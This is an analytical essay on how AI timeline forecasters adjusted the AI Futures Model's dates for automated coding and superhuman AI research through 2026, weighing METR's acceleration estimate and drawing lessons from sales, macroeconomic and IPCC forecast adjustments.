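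This argument applies better to the April models than to their successor. The benchmarks-and-gaps model listed the steps between a benchmark and the real job, and whoever writes such a list can forget one. The first stage of the December model mostly extrapolates a trend. During the years that trend covers, researchers kept hitting obstacles nobody had listed in advance, and the measured growth rate already includes the time they took to overcome them. A forgotten obstacle makes the extrapolation too early only if it is worse than the earlier ones. Kokotajlo doubted that many would be. He saw the past decade as a series of supposed limits that deep learning later overcame.

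The model can also leave out factors that would speed up progress. A reader of the announcement pointed out that METR tested most systems with basic scaffolding, the software that gives an AI system tools and manages its work. Better scaffolding can split a long project into pieces and catch mistakes early, so a system might automate coding with a shorter time horizon than the model requires. In AI Futures Project's replies, one of the modelers agreed that lowering the requirement a bit would be reasonable. The modeler had left scaffolding out because it didn't seem important enough to estimate, but said this may have been a mistake.

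Another reader, a physicist, thought a time horizon of ten years would already be superhuman, because few engineers do more than ten years of actual engineering in a career. Lowering Lifland's requirement from 125 years to ten removes more than three and a half doublings, which at five and a half months each take about 20 months, slightly more than Lifland's entire shift. But the physicist also rejected the accelerating curve in favour of a plain exponential, which would add years. An outsider who reviewed the model's assumptions could easily end up on either side of its median.

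After Lifland chose his discount, some evidence emerged about how large it should be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a much smaller model and finds the AI Futures Model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". A simpler model probably wouldn't have reproduced the dates if they were the result of a bug or an obscure interaction between parameters, which is a reason for a smaller discount for such mistakes. But the agreement doesn't test assumptions that both models share. METR's two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. Neither clearly makes the dates earlier or later, so both are better reasons to widen the forecast than to shift it.

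New evidence soon went against the shift as well, and Lifland's history of finding errors in one direction had not prepared him for it. By April 2026, after several months of fast progress in AI coding, he gave a median of mid-2030, a little earlier than the model's unadjusted December output. That doesn't show that he was wrong to make the shift, since AC had not arrived and a good forecast can still move.

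Unknown errors alone seem to justify the longer late tails that both authors adopted, but only a small shift in the median. Lifland's argument from specific omissions is more convincing. Data might delay AC, automated hardware production would probably speed up takeoff, and a critic can dispute the size of either effect.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper behind the shrinking formula, has since argued that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He reasons that well-informed people drawing on different fields and evidence have disagreed about AI timelines for years, so someone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that any of the others sees things more clearly. Ord adds that the best-known forecasters already have broad distributions. As an example, he splits Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI across American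 presidential terms.

| Presidential term | Probability that TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

Kokotajlo's median was about four years away. Ord thinks almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and so will miss most of what Kokotajlo believes. If Ord is right, the public rarely notices an adjustment like Kokotajlo's, which fattened the tails of his forecast but, unlike Lifland's shift, didn't change the number that newspapers print.

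Ord's argument supports fatter tails but not a fixed median. If the reason to widen a forecast is that other people may be right, the forecast should also move toward theirs. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20%. If Kokotajlo weighted Ord's forecast equally with his own and treated the two milestones as the same, his median would move from late 2030 to about 2034. One forecaster who replied to Ord said that taking other people's views into account had made the forecaster's own distribution a bit wider and its median later, and had also raised the probability of very early dates.

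By the same reasoning, a forecaster with later timelines than most of the field would move earlier, so this kind of deference brings modelers' forecasts closer together even as it widens each modeler's distribution. Ord suggests that a mixture of the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil made in 2023 would be a reasonable view. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved later and Erdil earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo widened his distribution because he doubted his own evidence, not out of deference to other forecasters, and his median stayed as far from everyone else's as before.

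Ord wants broad timelines mainly for planning. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have an effect, so a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first leaves the book with about 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, the same book would keep only about half. Fatter tails don't change that figure, because the book would have its effect close to his median date. They matter for plans with much earlier or later deadlines, such as safeguards a company might need by the end of 2026 or a research field that will take until 2050 to mature.

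## Three authors and one shared model: the 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, each time moving its dates earlier. In August, Brendan Halstead published his own parameters and adjustments alongside Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, so three people were now making forecasts with the same model.

In April, nearly all of the change came from the model's inputs. AI Futures Project explains that METR had updated its tasks and measured several new systems, and that time horizons had kept growing at the faster rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, that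 judgment alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, still two years apart.

### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

By August the authors no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, partly because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would amount to AC. So they added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

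All three methods estimate how capable AI must be to count as an AC, and the model then projects when AI will reach that level. With time horizons or revenue, an author extrapolates the trend to a value that seems equivalent to AC and finds the corresponding capability. For example, revenue at the leading company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The uplift method uses the model's curve for how coding automation rises with capability. The author enters the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the fitted curve gives the capability level at which AI could do all the coding.

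Each author then weighted the three methods, and the model averaged the resulting probabilities. A reader who looked up Kokotajlo's settings reported in a comment on AI Futures Project's August update that he gave uplift a weight of 49.9%. His adjustment looks smaller in August partly because this weighting already included some of the adjustment he had made by hand in December.

Kokotajlo's choice of weights made little difference because the three methods gave nearly the same date. He took this as a reason to be more confident, since he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. But he chose the parameters for all three methods, and they all rely on the same projection of effective compute. Their agreement suggests that his three guesses about what AC requires are consistent. If effective compute grows faster or slower than projected, all three dates will be wrong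 in the same direction.

Readers of the August update trusted revenue least as a measure of AI progress. A company can sell more AI services without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders, and competition can hold revenue down while capabilities rise. One reader doubted that uplift measures the right thing, because an AI system can make programmers many times faster and still be unable to run a project without them. Another reader replied that AI will probably take over the work gradually, so uplift should still show how close AI is to doing all of it.

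Nobody knows the current uplift well either. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after considering much lower and higher figures. The table shows what his simple uplift model would give with each figure, keeping his doubling time of five months and his required uplift of 20.

| Current uplift | Basis | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward | May 2029 |
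| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research work | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees in April 2026 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time, which moved the simple model's date six months toward Lifland's. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's model outputs therefore understates how much the two would have disagreed on their own.

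### The August adjustments

Kokotajlo moved AC one month earlier and made his distribution slightly narrower. He based the one-month shift on a comparison of real events with *AI 2027*. The scenario begins in April 2025 and, for this comparison, reaches AC 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace, reaching AC takes 2.3 years, until mid-2027. At 60%, AC would arrive in early 2028.

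This comparison is a weak reason for extra confidence. Kokotajlo was the scenario's lead author, so he was partly checking one of his own guesses against another. The pace also depends on what the team measures. Coding uplift, the method he trusted most, was much further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the team had lowered its estimate, for the scenario's start, of how much AI was helping.

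He also sped up the period after AC, as he had in December. One reader noticed that the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was December 2028, a month after the median for TED-AI. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should not arrive before one that can do AI research. Kokotajlo may have adjusted the TED-AI date by hand without making a matching change to the SAR date.

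Lifland again moved AC later, citing unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, as in December. The August update gives some support for the first reason, because it corrected two mistakes, and each correction led to later dates or a slower takeoff. Before the update, AI in the model benefited from better algorithms during takeoff with no time allowed for training a new system with them. The code was also based on the assumption that AI was not yet speeding up progress noticeably, and as this became less true, AC arrived too soon in the model.

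Halstead had more reasons, some for an earlier forecast and some for a later one. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, which he took as a sign that human-level coding was closer too. He also expected companies to spend more on AI than the model assumed, and thought the model might leave out some above-trend progress in 2026. But he worried that AI's poor judgment and imperfect alignment might slow the uplift trend, and he thought unknown factors should move the median later.

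His cuts to the model's probabilities for AC, to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, match a weight of 0.85 on the model in the shrinking formula, with 0.15 on a prior that gives about 3% by 2030 and 23% by 2035:

0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 3 ≈ 60

0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 23 ≈ 80

The weight on the model can't be much higher, because at 0.86 the prior's probability for 2030 is already about zero. If Halstead was implicitly shrinking toward a prior, he gave at least a seventh of the weight to something other than the model. The prior in this example assigns AC roughly as low a probability as Cotra's 2020 model assigned transformative AI, a much harder milestone.

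His takeoff adjustment is unusually easy to reproduce because he wrote it as a set of rules. He allowed for automated chip production by drawing a maximum length for each simulated takeoff (the time from AC to TED-AI), with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This halves the share of takeoffs longer than five years and removes three quarters of those longer than ten. He allowed for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel by giving each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, which removes a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months. Finally, he reweighted the runs so that their AC dates matched his stated forecast.

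Lifland and colleagues give the resulting distributions for AC.

| Chance that AC has arrived | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland | Earliest to latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 | 5 months |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 | 26 months |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 | about 40 years |

The August adjustments moved Kokotajlo's median earlier and Lifland's later, widening the gap between them. Most of the disagreement is in the late tail, though. Halstead and Kokotajlo give the same 10% date, but Halstead's 90% date is twenty years later.

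One reader found it odd that colleagues who shared a model published separate forecasts, and asked whether they were failing to persuade one another. Another found it informative that three people with similar information expected such different speeds. The separate forecasts are informative because an average would have hidden how much the date depends on whose judgment goes into the model.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

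In August, the authors decided to assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which makes their forecasts harder to compare with earlier ones. They thought such forecasts would be more informative than trying to guess how likely various slowdowns were. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance by mid-2030, and includes a 15% chance that a deliberate slowdown rules it out by then. If the forecaster now assumes there will be no slowdown, the same beliefs give 50% / 0.85, or about 59%. The median moves earlier even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Some of the authors had already been assuming no slowdown, so their figures need no such correction, but the August update doesn't identify them. The team also edited its older supplementary materials to match the new rule, so those materials now give a clearer condition than the early forecasts had.

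By then, a slowdown was a serious possibility. Anthropic's chief executive had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. Estimating when AC will actually arrive therefore requires combining the authors' dates with a separate estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

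### METR's estimate of acceleration

The November forecasts are mainly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined data on training, compute, staff and unreleased models. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

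According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

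METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR warned that AECI may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also warned that progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

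Lifland and colleagues were interested in the part of the acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of everything above the historical pace of 1, different estimates of the total give these results.

| Pace relative to history | Basis | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of the range METR considered plausible | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | Including models from other companies | 1.32 |
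| 1.9 | Main AECI estimate | 1.72 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 2.6 |

The authors used 1.7 for the overall pace of progress. Reaching that pace takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress doesn't depend only on researchers' work. If better algorithms normally account for half of progress and more compute for the other half, as the April 2025 models assumed, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Productivity would have to rise by more than that, since researchers also need compute for experiments. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick, informal answers as very weak evidence.

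Because of Anthropic's redactions, other forecasters had to rely heavily on METR's interpretation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Mother Jones also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR. She thought some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, and said the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

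### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used METR's result in two ways. They extrapolated several recent trends directly, and they filtered the AI Futures Model's simulations. To filter them, they ran the model with its existing parameter distributions, kept only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026, and looked at what happens next.

| Method | Date for SAR |
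|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
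| AI Futures Model, filtered for METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the effect of further automation, which several of the extrapolations leave out. In the simulations that survive the filter, AI also tends to have better research taste already, typically matching a median researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required AI to have sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the filtered model gave a later date. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the simulations that survived the original filter had accelerated even faster.

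Filtering is a way to identify which of the model's possible histories we are in, assuming the model is correct. But even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of simulations reached a 1.7-fold acceleration that soon. If the model was wrong about something important, the few simulations that match METR's figure may do so for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to the following year. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. This uncertainty is a good reason to give substantial weight to the simpler extrapolations, most of which still point to the second half of 2027.

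All the authors now expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. At least one of them seems to have adjusted the model's TED-AI date later. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as AI Futures' median for TED-AI. If that is the filtered model's median, the model's probability of TED-AI before 2028 is above 50%, and an author who stated 35% lowered it substantially.

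The authors' SAR medians moved closer together between August and November. In August, Kokotajlo's was December 2028 and Lifland's was about 2030, a gap of one to two years. In November, all of the authors' medians fell in 2027. But their disagreement about the chance of TED-AI before 2028 probably grew. Kokotajlo's August estimate was the highest, at about 23%, which left room for a gap of at most 23 points. If 35% and 65% were the lowest and highest individual forecasts in November, the gap had grown to 30 points.

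The convergence on SAR is weak evidence that 2027 is right. The forecasts converged largely because all three authors had read the same report, most of whose evidence was secret. If METR's estimate is too high, all three forecasts will be too early.

METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration is hard to reconcile with the comparison Kokotajlo made in August. The authors calculated that this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but in August they had judged reality to be well behind the scenario. If everything in the scenario were happening five months early, AC would have arrived around August 2026. But METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant. Either AI can speed up research considerably before it automates coding, or the estimate is too high. In the first case, being ahead of the scenario on acceleration is weaker evidence of when full automation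 will arrive.

### Doubts about 2027

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but thought it went somewhat too far. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also asked why METR's result surprised so many people. AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least a 1.5-fold speed-up.

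Mowshowitz's complaint is reasonable when applied to forecasters who ignored what the companies were saying, but less fair to those who had considered such claims and discounted them, since companies benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough. METR's report gave those forecasters a source with less to gain, although it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. METR's main estimate suggests that was too low, but the estimate that includes other companies' models would make his forecast almost exactly right.

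Ramez Naam rejects the trends more fundamentally. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes real research tasks. At 80% reliability, AI handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

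A fixed 33-fold gap would not by itself ruin a forecast, because it amounts to about five doublings, or just under two years if each doubling takes four and a half months. Forecasters had also allowed for some of the gap. Lifland allowed for a factor of 20 in April 2025, and raising that to 33 adds only about three months.

Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, no fixed allowance for the gap will be enough. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI messier work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

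His criticism applies more directly to the November forecasts than to the August ones, which relied most on coding uplift. METR's main estimate in November came from a benchmark index, and a company could make rapid progress on benchmarks without getting much better at running its own research. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the apparent acceleration but do not settle how much AI contributed. If AI contributed less than METR thinks, the authors' filter kept the wrong simulations.

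ronbodkin put a similar objection into the model itself. His version separates two parts of research taste. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which a company can check by running them. The other is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check and so harder to train. He kept AI Futures' rate of improvement for the first, at three standard deviations per year of normal progress, and assumed half a standard deviation for the second. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. If both improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027. A single assumption about hard-to-check judgment therefore moves the date by 20 months, and his choice of half a standard deviation is itself largely a judgment.

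### Were the discounts toward later dates a mistake?

Lifland had set his AC forecast later than his model's output in April 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. His August median for AC was January 2030. By November he expected SAR in 2027, and since SAR can do everything an AC can, his AC median must have moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. Kokotajlo's forecasts had also moved earlier with every update in 2026.

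That pattern alone doesn't show that the discounts were wrong. Neither AC nor SAR has arrived, and the updates relied on overlapping evidence, so three moves in the same direction are less remarkable than three independent ones would be. METR's result also barely distinguishes a discounted forecast from the model's own output. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026, and a forecaster puts a weight of 0.85 on the model and the rest on a prior in which it can't happen that soon. The forecaster's probability is then 3.4%. The acceleration would be unlikely under either forecast, and only slightly more so with the discount.

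The case for shifting the median later became weaker, however. Until then, the mistakes people had found had mostly made the dates too early, as Lifland expected. If METR is right, the model also contained a large mistake that made its dates too late. Nobody would have found it by checking the code, because the code could correctly implement equations that underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

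Forecasters would have been better prepared if they had put more probability on early dates. The model gave a 1.7-fold acceleration a 4% chance. Giving the model a weight of 0.9, and a weight of 0.1 to the view that AI was about to speed up research dramatically, which gave that acceleration a 50% chance, would have raised the overall probability to 8.6%. Kokotajlo had widened his distribution in this way in December, but he narrowed it in August because his three methods agreed. The authors published adjusted forecasts for AC, TED-AI and superintelligence, but their 4% figure came from the model alone, so METR's result tests the model much more directly than it tests their adjustments.

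## Where adjustments have been checked against outcomes: sales, economic and climate forecasts

Nobody can yet check whether Lifland's discount or Kokotajlo's wider tails made their forecast dates more accurate, because no Automated Coder exists yet. Companies have a much longer record of adjustments and outcomes, because they adjust computer forecasts of their sales every week or month and soon learn how much they sold. Economists who adjust models of national economies also have a much longer record. Climate scientists can't check their forecasts for 2100 yet, but they have published a rule for how far to trust their models.

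### Sales forecasts at four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software extrapolated a product's past sales, and staff then changed some of the results to allow for promotions, price changes and other events the software did not account for. On average, the changes made forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies.

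Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, shows that the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted only 8% to 14%, depending on the product group, but it supplied most of the data, so the share across all companies was 19%. The table shows the size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, for adjusted forecasts only.

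| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

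When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the mean error rose by ten points, so a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many mildly helpful ones. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that upward and downward adjustments together reduced the mean error by 3.6 points. Downward adjustments alone would have reduced it by about nine points across the same forecasts.

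Large adjustments helped more than small ones. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, which is little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin think people risk a large change only when they have good information, and make many small ones just to show they are doing their job. They blame the poor upward adjustments on optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

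The retailer's forecasters often estimated how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and they called that figure a forecast too. Their upward adjustments look very inaccurate when scored against average demand, but that comparison is unfair. It would be similarly unfair to score a forecast that allows for government intervention against a model that assumes none.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger and more recent analysis, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments again did worse, and large downward ones did best. But there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to cues that had little to do with future sales. This undermines,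 at least as a general account, the explanation that large adjustments work because forecasters have such information.

These results don't support moving AI dates later. A sales forecaster who raises a forecast is moving it toward what the company hopes for. Neither an earlier nor a later AI date is optimistic in this way, because an earlier date may be good news to someone who sells AI and terrible news to someone who expects AI to be dangerous.

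### Economists who adjust their own models

Macroeconomic models resemble timeline models more closely because they contain many equations and many judgments about inputs. Measuring the effect of adjustment requires the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same model, but forecasters rarely publish both. In 1990 Stephen McNees, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained both from four prominent American forecasters for up to 21 economic variables over about three years.

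| Horizon | Forecasts that adjustment improved | Forecaster–variable pairs with lower typical error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 62% | 54 of 71 |
| Four quarters ahead | 57% | 48 of 71 |
| Eight quarters ahead | 58% | 45 of 71 |

Typical error here is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. The first row is based on 841 forecasts. The other rows are based on fewer forecasts, over overlapping periods, so the decline with distance is only suggestive.

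The differences between variables suggest that adjustment helped partly because forecasters had newer data than the model. Adjustment improved 90% of the one-quarter forecasts of short-term interest rates, but only 36% of those for imports. Forecasters could look up current interest rates, which were not yet in the model's quarterly data. They had no reliable current figures for imports, and would have done better not to adjust those forecasts. But newer data wasn't the only reason adjustment helped, since it also improved forecasts of corporate profits, for which figures arrive late.

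McNees also measured whether the adjustments were the right size, using the ratio

J = (published forecast − model forecast) / (outcome − model forecast)

Suppose a model forecasts growth of 2%, the economist publishes 2.5%, and growth turns out to be 3%. Then J, the adjustment divided by the model's error, is 0.5, and the adjustment removed half of the error. If growth had been 2.1%, J would be 5, and the adjustment would have increased the error from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. A negative J means the economist moved the forecast the wrong way. An adjustment improves the forecast whenever J is between 0 and 2.

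The manufacturers' sales forecasts can be sorted in the same way, and the two sets of results are remarkably alike.

| Adjustment | Economists, one quarter ahead | Manufacturers' sales forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction (J below 0) | 26% | 32% |
| Right direction, too small (J from 0 to 1) | 46% | 40% |
| Right direction, too large (J above 1) | 28% | 29% |

McNees concludes that economists adjusted too aggressively more often than too timidly, 54% to 46%, but this counts every move in the wrong direction as too aggressive. Among adjustments in the right direction, more were too small than too large. Forecasters don't know in advance which of their adjustments point the wrong way, so a more useful measure is the single weight on the adjustments that would have worked best across all of them. By a loose standard of 50% confidence, that weight was below 1 for 32 of the 71 pairs, meaning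 that the economist should have stayed closer to the model, and above 1 for 13. In terms of the formula for shrinking toward a prior, these economists gave their models too little weight more often than too much.

Dutch evidence is more favourable to judgment. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis forecasts with a large model of the economy, and its experts adjust the results before publication. Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (2011), in *One model and various experts*, re-created the model's forecasts for 1997 to 2008 and found the experts' versions far more accurate, especially at short horizons. The model was biased for a range of variables, and the experts removed much of that bias. Shifting the central forecast was right in this case because the model kept missing in the same direction and the experts could learn this from years of outcomes.

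Both studies concern single-number forecasts, whereas a timeline forecast is a whole distribution. Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, examined distributions for British growth and inflation. They altered a statistical model's distribution as little as possible to match the professional forecasters' mean, then did the same for the variance and for the skew (how lopsided the distribution is), so that they could test each kind of judgment separately. Judgments about the mean tended to improve accuracy at short horizons, but not all the judgments helped. A forecaster who is good at shifting a distribution may therefore still be bad at choosing its width.

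An adjustment can also be worth making even if it doesn't improve the individual forecast. Van Dijk and Franses (2019), in *Combining expert-adjusted forecasts*, show that an average of several adjusted forecasts can beat an average of the underlying model forecasts, even when no individual adjusted forecast beats its own model. This can happen when experts make different mistakes, which partly cancel in the average.

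### The IPCC's rule for widening

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. For its Fifth Assessment Report, in 2013, it had projections from dozens of climate models. Under the highest emissions scenario, the middle 90% of the models' results ranged from 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1986–2005. The IPCC called this range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, rather than treating it as a 90% interval. It did the same for the other scenarios, and stated the rule in a note to the table of results.

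The IPCC expressed less confidence than the models' ranges implied because models can agree and still be wrong. The set consisted of whatever models research groups had built, and nobody had chosen them to represent everything that might be true about the climate. Many share code and assumptions, so they can share mistakes. Other evidence also allowed for a wider range. For the transient climate response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year, the models' 90% range was about 1.2 to 2.4°C. After also considering observations, the IPCC judged 1.0 to 2.5°C only "likely".

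If warming follows a bell curve and the range from 2.6 to 4.8°C contains exactly two thirds of the probability, the 90% range is about 1.8 to 5.6°C, which is 1.7 times as wide and still centred on 3.7°C. Since "likely" means at least 66%, the rule can't widen the range much more than this.

Widening Halstead's August 2026 model output for an Automated Coder by a factor of 1.7 around its median, again assuming a bell curve on a suitable scale, turns a 70% chance by January 2030 into about 62%, and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035 into about 77%. Halstead stated 60% and 80%. His adjustment was about as large as the one climate scientists made to models based on far more physics, so it looks modest by comparison, though there is no sign that he had the IPCC in mind.

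The IPCC treated model projections differently depending on the period. For 2016–2035, it gave a likely warming range of 0.3 to 0.7°C, lower than the models alone would suggest, partly because some models had simulated faster warming than had occurred.

In its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC replaced the general discount with corrections to the projections. Several newer models were very sensitive to carbon dioxide and overestimated past warming. The IPCC therefore constrained the projections by how well models reproduced observed warming, and combined them with a separate assessment of climate sensitivity based on several kinds of evidence. It then called the resulting 5–95% range "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%. Under the highest-emissions scenario, that range was 3.3 to 5.7°C above late nineteenth-century temperatures.

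AI Futures Project used a similar principle when it filtered its simulations by METR's estimate of acceleration. But it relied on that one disputed estimate, whereas the IPCC constrained its models with more than a century of temperature records. A timeline modeler with such limited data still needs something like the older rule.

No one has scored the end-of-century forecasts from either of the IPCC's methods. The methods show how an institution can make an adjustment uniform and public, but not that two thirds was the right number.

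### Getting out of model-land

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith give a general argument for such adjustments in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019). They use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. A probability calculated there is the share of simulations that produce some result. It can be treated as a probability about the real world only if there is reason to think that model-land corresponds to the real world.

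"Escape from Model-Land" describes two ways to get from a model's output to a conclusion about the real world. If a forecaster makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly, as in weather forecasting, the outcomes show how far to trust the model. If the model extrapolates to conditions nobody has observed, there are no such outcomes, and experts have to judge how relevant its results are. More simulations can't replace that judgment, because every simulation shares the model's assumptions. Forecasting AI timelines is the second kind of problem, so on this view a modeler who publishes only the model output has left out a necessary judgment about its relevance.

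Psychologists in an older tradition are much more critical of judgment. McNees quotes the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong's advice, "Don't trust your common sense", which reflects many experiments in which people's biases made their predictions worse. Someone still has to decide whether a model applies, as Thompson and Smith argue, but that doesn't show that any particular judgment is good. In sales and economics, where people could check, between a quarter and a third of adjustments went the wrong way. McNees thought it was a mistake either to ask forecasters not to adjust or to accept their adjustments at face value, especially when they give no reasons.

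The experts who judge whether a timeline model applies to the real world are usually the people who built it. They have spent months thinking in its terms, so their intuitions about the real world may already come partly from the model.

### What timeline modelers can borrow

Forecasters got the best results when they knew something specific that their model left out, such as a planned promotion or this month's interest rate. Halstead's allowance for automated chip production and adjustments for a data shortage also account for something specific that a model leaves out. But a planner usually knows that a promotion will happen and has seen earlier ones, while nobody has seen AI automate a chip factory.

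The sales data contain no close counterpart to a discount for unknown errors. The IPCC's rule is the closest precedent, and it widened the range without moving the centre. The Dutch experts moved the centre, but they had twelve years of forecasts and outcomes. Lifland had a list of corrections to his own code, mostly in the same direction. That is some evidence of bias, but much weaker evidence than a series of missed forecasts.

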